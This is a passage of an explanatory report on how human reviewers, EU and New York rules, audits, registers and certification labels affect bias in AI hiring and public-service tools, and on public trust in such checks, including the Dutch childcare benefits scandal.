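In *The Anchoring Effect, Algorithmic Fairness, and the Limits of Information Transparency*, Rhue tested whether telling reviewers about a bias reduces its influence, using software that recognises emotions in faces and may score demographic groups differently. People labelled the emotions in two sets of photographs after seeing commercial systems' scores and measures of how fair those scores were. They still tended to anchor on the scores, meaning that their own judgements stayed close to them. The effect was weaker for emotions that are easy to recognise.

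To offset a bias, people would have to rely less on the system's scores for the groups it misjudges and keep using the rest. Rhue found no evidence that disclosure led people to do this, and some evidence that it made their labels less consistent with the expressions in the photographs. In the Commission's experiment, professionals were also no less likely to follow the generic system when warned about it. In another experiment, described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

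The evidence for bias training is somewhat more promising but still weak. Wilson, Sim and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test before screening CVs and others take it afterwards. The test, which takes about five minutes and is common in workplace training, measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Choices were about 13 percentage points less stereotypical among those who took it first. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the differences between individual pairs of conditions was. Participants' test scores did not predict their decisions, so any reminder about stereotypes may have the same benefit. The experiment did not show how long the benefit lasts.

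The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed wanted more practical help, namely guidance on when to override the system and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Employers can provide guidance more easily than feedback, because they never see how rejected applicants would have performed. The interviews covered only 13 volunteers, who saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. Training may not overcome this reluctance.

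The legal pressure to train staff has weakened. The AI Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since the 2026 amendments, they need only take measures to support such knowledge, according to EDRi.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Reviewers who record a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation cannot anchor on it when making that first decision. The Washington experiment indirectly supports this approach, because participants without AI advice chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. But the experiment did not test whether people keep their first choice after seeing a recommendation that contradicts it.

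The method also uses up most of the time that the software was meant to save, and its value depends on the reviewers' own biases. The Italian and German professionals favoured some groups when they worked alone, as did Amsterdam's caseworkers. An employer could spend less time by using the method on a random sample of applications. Comparing the reviewers' independent choices with the system's recommendations would then show where they differ, but not which is right.

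### Dashboards and records of overrides

A dashboard that displays selection rates by group would show differences that reviewers cannot see in single cases. None of these experiments tested one, so the argument for it rests on arithmetic. It requires data on group membership, some of which the law restricts. Even if the true rates were equal, weekly tests at the 5% level would have a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year, so testing cumulative figures at a few planned dates would be more reliable.

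The dashboard is more useful to a compliance team than to a recruiter. A recruiter who sees that too few women are advancing can do little except favour the next woman, which could itself be direct discrimination. A compliance team can look for the cause, such as the penalty for career breaks, and have the provider change the model.

Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring the overrides as well. In the earlier audit example, the scorer advanced 480 of 1,000 men and 360 of 1,000 women. Suppose a recruiter then reinstates 10% of the rejected men and 5% of the rejected women.

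| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced by the scorer | 480 | 360 | 0.75 |
| Reinstated by the recruiter | 52 | 32 | |
| Advanced in total | 532 | 392 | 0.74 |

The recruiter has helped 32 women but slightly widened the gap. This would be visible only in a log that records the recommendation, the final decision and the applicant's group. EU law already requires a similar group-level check for platform work. Under the Platform Work Directive, companies that use algorithms to manage delivery riders and other platform workers must evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years.

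### Impact assessments and the EU database

Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and how they will respond if the harm occurs. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and businesses that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private retailer that buys a system to score CVs does not have to carry out this assessment.

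An assessment can expose a bad plan, such as using scores for a purpose they were not designed for. But Article 27 does not require the deployer to measure selection rates, so even a careful assessment could list discrimination as a risk without establishing whether it occurs. The 2026 amendments let deployers refer to their data protection impact assessment where the two assessments overlap. EDRi accepts that this could avoid duplication but fears that some deployers will skip the rest of the assessment. It adds that most organisations concentrate on data security in their data protection assessments, and a system can discriminate even when its data are secure.

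The Act also sets up a public EU database. Providers must register most high-risk systems there before selling them, and public authorities must register their use of these systems. Journalists and researchers could therefore learn about a welfare model before it affects anyone. Private employers, however, do not have to register their use of a hiring tool.

A provider may decide that its system is not high-risk even though it is used in a field such as hiring. The European Commission proposed to stop requiring providers to register these systems. The final text keeps the requirement, but EDRi reports that providers no longer have to publish their reasons for the exemption or the countries where they sell the system. Outsiders will be able to see that a provider has exempted itself but may be unable to judge whether the exemption is justified.

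### Equality bodies, complaints and courts

Other institutions mostly act after someone has suffered harm. Equality bodies are public organisations that investigate discrimination and support its victims. Article 77 gives them and similar bodies access to the documents that the Act requires companies to keep on high-risk systems. These documents could include a description of the label, which would have exposed the fault in the US hospital algorithm without access to the model.

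Under the 2026 amendments, equality bodies obtain the documents through market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that enforce the Act, instead of directly. EDRi expects this to cause delays, especially in sensitive areas such as policing and migration. Equality bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws. The documents exist before a system is released, so an equality body could examine them then, but it will seldom have a reason to ask until somebody complains.

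People affected by a high-risk system can complain to a market surveillance authority and, for many important decisions, ask the deployer to explain the system's role. A rejected applicant has even less information than a reviewer, because they see only their own result. Complaints are therefore more useful when an equality body or a trade union collects them and compares results across groups.

Courts can decide how much human involvement is enough. *Better together*, an article on human oversight in the AI Act, traces the legal link between human intervention and fairness to two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, one on airline passenger data and one on the German credit agency Schufa. The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In the Schufa case, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A lender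 therefore cannot avoid the restriction simply by having an employee approve whatever outcome the score indicates. The same reasoning could apply to some hiring tools if reviewers copy their recommendations as closely as the Washington participants did.

### The audit of New York City's own AI

New York City has had a public register of its agencies' algorithms for several years, and the State Comptroller has inspected the wider scheme twice. The city's Local Law 35 requires each agency to list annually the tools that rely on machine learning or predictive analytics and play a part in its decisions about the public. The register for 2025 lists 86 tools at 19 agencies, up from 31 tools at 11 agencies in 2022, according to Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026). The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) presents the record numbers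 as evidence of growing transparency, but they could equally reflect growing use of AI.

Agencies have until the end of December to report their tools, and the technology office publishes the results by the end of the following March, so a tool introduced in January 2025 could have affected people for more than a year before it appeared in the register. Agencies also certify their own entries. At a council hearing recorded in citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024), the office acknowledged that it could not independently verify them all, though it was willing to follow up on concerns about particular tools.

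In 2023 the Comptroller examined four agencies, including the police and the child welfare service, and described the city's approach to AI as incomplete and ad hoc. A follow-up audit dated August 27, 2026 found that the city had only partially implemented each of the three resulting recommendations. As of April, according to Smart Cities Dive, the technology office had not finished its requirements for approving AI tools or its procedures for ensuring data quality and monitoring accuracy and bias. The city still lacked an agreed definition of AI, which makes it harder to determine what belongs in the register.

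Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) adds that the city had no complete inventory of its tools and no formal process for public complaints. The city had begun to assess the risks of AI tools, but the assessments were voluntary or consultative, so an agency with a risky tool could decline. The Comptroller credited the city with some progress, such as preliminary guidance on generative AI and a steering committee.

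The audit examined procedures and did not measure selection rates or errors by group. It shows that the city had no dependable way of finding out whether its tools discriminate, but not that any of them does. Eight months earlier, the same Comptroller had criticised the city's enforcement of bias audits at private employers. New York required these audits yearly from companies but not from its own agencies.

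The state government has similar problems. Zou (2026), in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*, reports that in the state's first attempt to track its use of AI, only 13 of about 100 agencies reported a use that could directly affect the public. Critics suspect that the guidelines are too ambiguous. Because each agency interprets them for itself, the list cannot show whether the other agencies have nothing to report. In an earlier audit, the Comptroller found that none of the state agencies it examined reviewed their AI for bias periodically (Government Technology, *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*).

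The city council has passed laws to fill some of these gaps. They require a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to analyse the tools that agencies use, evaluate their risks and set up a process for complaints. The office was due by June 2026. Route Fifty reported that by the end of August the city had budgeted for six positions but had announced nothing further about the office's work.

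## Surveys and experiments on public trust

Supporters of audits, registers and oversight offices also expect them to reassure the people AI systems affect. Surveys find wide support for such checks, and experiments show that a certification label can raise trust in a system. But people often respond to the label without learning anything about how the system treats different groups.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

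*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of trust from research on organisations: a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions without being able to monitor them. In this sense, an applicant trusts a CV scorer if they willingly let it judge them although they cannot check how it works. Trustworthiness consists of the qualities that would justify this willingness, such as competence and integrity. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) stresses that trust varies between systems, people and contexts, so a single figure for "trust in AI" can mislead.

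People's reliance on an AI system, such as applying through it or following its advice, can differ from the trust they express in it. In the University of Washington hiring experiment, some participants who called the AI's advice unimportant still followed it. A jobseeker may also apply through a system they distrust because every employer nearby uses one.

Even a change in behaviour can be hard to interpret. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers in which participation was about a quarter lower when the researchers disclosed that AI would do the matching. The paper studies jobseekers' expectations of competition, so some may have stayed away because they expected more rivals rather than because they distrusted the AI.

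A safeguard can make a system more trustworthy without affecting trust. When the maker of the US hospital algorithm replaced its faulty label, few patients would have known. A safeguard can also raise trust without making a system more trustworthy. Suppose half of all applicants are willing to use a hiring tool, whether it is fair or biased. If any provider can award itself a badge that raises that share to 70%, more applicants will use biased tools. A badge helps applicants only if fair tools are more likely to earn it than biased ones.

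For the same reason, a fall in trust can be a correct response to bad news, even when it extends to other systems. Suppose someone thinks a city's oversight is equally likely to be good, in which case 5% of its systems are biased, or poor, in which case 40% are. They would expect 22.5% of the systems to be biased. If a randomly chosen system turns out to be biased, the chance that oversight is poor rises to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05), or 89%, and the expected share of biased systems rises to 36%. These estimates should rise less if journalists found the system by looking for the worst one.

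### Surveys on independent checks and regulation

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for the University of Melbourne and KPMG report *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). They randomly assigned each person to questions about generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general.

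The table shows the share of respondents who agreed at least somewhat with each statement beginning "I would be more willing to trust an AI system if…".

| Condition | Agreed |
|---|---|
| People can opt out of having their data used | 86% |
| Someone monitors its accuracy and reliability | 84% |
| Organisations train their staff to use it responsibly | 84% |
| Humans can correct, override or challenge its output | 84% |
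| Laws, regulations or policies govern responsible use | 84% |
| It adheres to international AI standards | 83% |
| It is clear who is accountable if something goes wrong | 82% |
| An independent third party assures it | 74% |

Independent assurance, the option closest to an audit, came last, though three in four people supported it. The statement did not identify the third party or specify what it would check, which may have made assurance less appealing than a right to opt out.

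In the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, average agreement across these measures rose from 72% to 80%. The surveys sampled different people, so the rise does not show that individuals changed their minds.

Such questions probably overstate the effect of safeguards. Few people would object to monitoring a system's accuracy, and respondents did not have to accept a higher price or a slower decision in return. "More willing" also includes people who went from complete distrust to slightly less, and who would still refuse to use the system. The published figures combine all four uses of AI, so they do not show what people want from hiring tools.

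Seventy percent of respondents thought AI needed regulation, and only 43% considered existing laws and safeguards sufficient. Those who did tended to trust AI more (a correlation of 0.67), but this does not show that better laws would raise trust. Since 83% of respondents did not know of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country, many who judged the rules sufficient had no particular rule in mind. They may have trusted AI first and assumed that someone was regulating it.

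KPMG, one of the largest auditing firms, helped fund the research and has a commercial interest in demand for assurance. The university's researchers state that they worked independently, and the low ranking of third-party assurance is contrary to that interest.

People can support audits of AI and still deeply distrust it. *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) surveyed 100 students and found that 70% endorsed regular audits of AI outputs as a way to address bias, but only 16.3% were comfortable with AI in hiring. These answers do not show how many of the remaining students would become comfortable if the AI were audited. StaffingHub, a recruitment trade publication, reports that only 21% of candidates in 2026 thought most employers used AI responsibly.

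### Experiments with certification labels

Researchers can test whether a safeguard changes attitudes by telling only some participants about it. De Almeida and colleagues asked participants to imagine applying for a job at a company that used "MyJob", a fictional AI system, to decide whom to interview. Some saw a label certifying the system as trustworthy AI. All participants then rated the system's competence and their intention to use such systems from 1 to 7.

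| Participants | Label | Increase in perceived competence | Increase in intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 people, mostly in Germany | Simple | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| 232 people, mostly in Germany | Simple | 2.06 | 2.21 |
| The same 232 people | Detailed | 2.63 | 2.46 |
| 846 people, nearly all in the UK | Detailed | 0.79 | 0.64 |

The British figures are the most reliable because the researchers recruited that sample to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity, while they recruited the two smaller samples through social media and personal messages. In the British experiment, the label raised the average rating of competence from 4.3 to 5.1, from roughly neutral to mildly positive. Intention to use rose from 3.4 to 4.0, which is only the midpoint of the scale.

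The British participants read that a specialised foundation had awarded the label after experts checked the system against criteria from a European Commission expert group. They were not told what the experts had found about any group of applicants. The detailed label listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and in the German study it raised perceived competence by about half a point more than the simple label did. Both labels stood for the same certification, so the extra trust came from the description.

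The label worked about equally well for consequential decisions, such as job and university applications, and for music and television recommendations. Scharowski (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, had found that people cared more about labels when the stakes were high. Interviews in that study also showed that labels could ease worries about privacy more readily than worries about a model's performance. An audit for discrimination concerns performance, so a general label may reassure people about something other than discrimination. An interviewee in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) similarly distinguished trusting AI in general from trusting a label as evidence of a model's performance.

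Labels can also reduce trust in systems that lack them. In the British experiment, each participant rated two systems. The second never had a label, and participants rated its competence lower when the first system had one (3.9) than when it did not (4.2). Their intention to use it fell by a similar amount. This could encourage providers to seek certification, but it could also hurt small providers that have fair systems but cannot afford the assessment. Participants read that the second system had no label, whereas real applicants might not notice.

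These experiments measured people's intentions towards imaginary systems immediately after they saw an unfamiliar label. The researchers did not check whether participants understood the label. Its effect could fade as labels become common, or reverse if a certified system turned out to discriminate.

### Who does the checking

Most people have neither the expertise nor the information to judge an AI system themselves. In *Designing for trust*, Leidorf-Tidå and König argue that people therefore depend on intermediaries such as regulators, and that their view of the intermediary may matter more than their view of the system.

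Blösser and Weihrauch (2024), in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, tested how much the certifier's identity matters. They asked 404 UK adults, recruited to be representative, how much they each approved of a single type of organisation certifying AI for eight kinds of decision, including social housing, mortgages and medical imaging.

| Certifier | Average approval (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
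| Government | 4.79 |
| Non-profit organisation | 4.47 |
| Commercial third party | 4.19 |
| The company itself | 4.17 |

Approval was significantly higher for certification by government than for certification by commercial certifiers or by the companies themselves. No other difference between certifiers was significant. The preference for government appeared in decisions about health and safety, but approval did not differ significantly between certifiers for housing, pensions, mortgages and insurance, where discrimination law often applies.

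Commercial certifiers and self-certification scored almost equally, which suggests that people give little weight to an auditor's independence. A modest preference could still exist, because the 95% interval for the difference, based on the published figures, is about half a point in either direction. All participants had also read that the certifier would test the AI against the same international standards, so they may reasonably have assumed that the company would do the same checks as an outsider.

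In an earlier pilot, 302 people judged all the certifiers, and the differences were larger. People may care about independence when they can compare certifiers, but an applicant who sees a single badge on a website cannot make that comparison.

None of these experiments directly tested whether people can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. Researchers could test this by showing some participants an audit based on real applicants and others an audit based on random numbers, both with an impact ratio of 0.97. If both groups trusted the tool equally, the audit's quality did not affect their trust.

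### Job adverts and claims of fairness

Xiong and Kim, in *Communicating with job candidates about the ethical use of AI*, tested messages closer to what applicants would see in New York. In three experiments, participants read adverts from a fictitious company that used AI in hiring. Some adverts mentioned a third-party audit, while others offered candidates information about the AI. Participants trusted the company more after reading either kind of advert than after reading one that mentioned AI without such information.

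Participants responded better to the mention of an audit than to the offer of information when the advert described AI as making hiring faster. The reverse was true when the advert discussed unconscious bias. Participants remained largely sceptical that AI could reduce bias, even when the company had an audit, so bias audits may be least persuasive on the question of bias.

Claiming that a tool is fair can be worse than saying nothing. The University of Kansas article *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* describes an experiment with nearly 250 people. The researchers concluded that applicants would not believe an employer that called its AI unbiased, and might resent the claim. Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest, in *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, likewise report limits to what governments can achieve by telling citizens that their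 AI is trustworthy.

These results do not necessarily conflict with the large effects of labels. A label presents the judgement of outside experts, whereas a claim of fairness comes from the company that benefits from it. The label experiments also measured general trust and did not draw attention to discrimination.

### Reactions to biased algorithms and biased people

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues report eight studies of hiring. They found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less likely to consider the company legally liable. One plausible reason is that people do not think software is motivated by hatred.

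The same studies found that people praised companies less when an algorithm reduced gender inequality than when employees did. An employer that fixes a biased tool may therefore gain little in reputation, which weakens one incentive to look for bias.

Lower outrage does not mean higher trust. A rejected applicant could feel less anger towards a biased CV scorer than towards a biased recruiter and still refuse to use the scorer again. Outrage leads people to complain, sue or demand reform, so if people are less outraged by biased software, they may put less pressure on the companies that use it.

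Public bodies may not benefit from this leniency. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Participants held a public organisation no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than by a person. However, they held it more responsible when it had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside company had. An agency could therefore escape some blame by buying a system, even though it would still choose how to use the results.

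It is unclear why people excused companies more than public bodies, because the two sets of studies also differed in other ways. Bigman and colleagues measured outrage and legal liability in hiring, while Alon-Barkat and colleagues measured responsibility in public services. Dutch participants may also have been thinking of a real case.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which influenced the design of Amsterdam's Smart Check, came to light in 2020. Thompson (2024) recounts in *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* that tax officials had racially profiled the parents they falsely accused of fraud. The government had set an algorithm to treat dual nationality and a "foreign-sounding name" as signs of possible fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

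The algorithm caused only part of the harm. It selected parents for checks, but officials often demanded repayment of a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, which left many families in debt. Until 2019 the country's highest administrative court upheld this strict reading of the law. Ranchordas (2024) therefore discusses officials' discretion as well as automated decisions.

If the same officials had used an algorithm that selected parents at random, it would have removed the ethnic profiling, but families with small mistakes in their paperwork would still have faced ruinous demands. If officials had kept the biased algorithm but checked each case fairly and asked only for the amount overpaid, migrants would still have faced more checks than others, but far fewer would have fallen into debt. The algorithm's bias was also partly the institution's conduct, because people chose nationality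 as a warning sign.

A fall in trust in the Dutch government after the scandal would not show how much damage the algorithm had done. Parents could have lost trust because of the profiling, the repayment demands or the courts' failure to protect them, and the pandemic also affected public opinion in those years. Researchers could separate some of these effects by describing a benefits case to participants and independently varying whether an algorithm or an official selected the family and whether the agency corrected its mistake or resisted doing so. Alon-Barkat and colleagues compared algorithms with people but did not isolate the effect of how an agency behaves afterwards.

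Someone whom the tax authority had falsely accused would have had good reason to trust both the algorithm and the officials less. Compensation, a fairer repayment rule and a working appeals process would have addressed more of what went wrong than a new label on the software, which would not have been a good reason to restore that trust.

### Publishing unfavourable results

Some evidence suggests that organisations can gain trust by being candid. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, asked people to judge descriptions of AI companies that varied in five respects, including reliability and data quality. Transparency and benevolence had the strongest effects on trust. Xiong and Kim's participants also preferred a company that offered information.

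But a company can offer information without revealing anything damaging. None of these experiments tested how applicants respond when an employer publishes a damaging result, such as an impact ratio of 0.7, and explains what it has changed. Applicants might admire the honesty, or they might remember only the ratio and apply elsewhere.

In theory, competition could push even companies with poor results to publish. Suppose four employers have impact ratios of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, and applicants assume that any employer that doesn't publish has the average ratio for such employers. If none publish, that average is 0.80, so the two best employers gain by publishing. The average for the other two is then 0.70, which gives the employer with 0.75 a reason to publish too. Applicants can then infer that the last employer has the worst result.

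This reasoning holds only if applicants know which employers have an audit and notice when one is missing. The British label experiment met that condition because participants were told that a system had no label. In New York, few employers published audits, so applicants could not tell what a missing audit meant. An employer that published nothing therefore lost little and avoided the legal risk of publishing a low ratio.

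Voluntary publication is thus likely to favour good results, regardless of how applicants view candour. A public list of employers that must publish would show which ones had not, and enforcement would penalise them. Employers could still avoid reporting bad results by using automated tools less, narrowing the audit or choosing a lenient auditor. Publication rules would therefore also need to specify what the auditor must test, or employers could comply while disclosing less of what applicants need to know.
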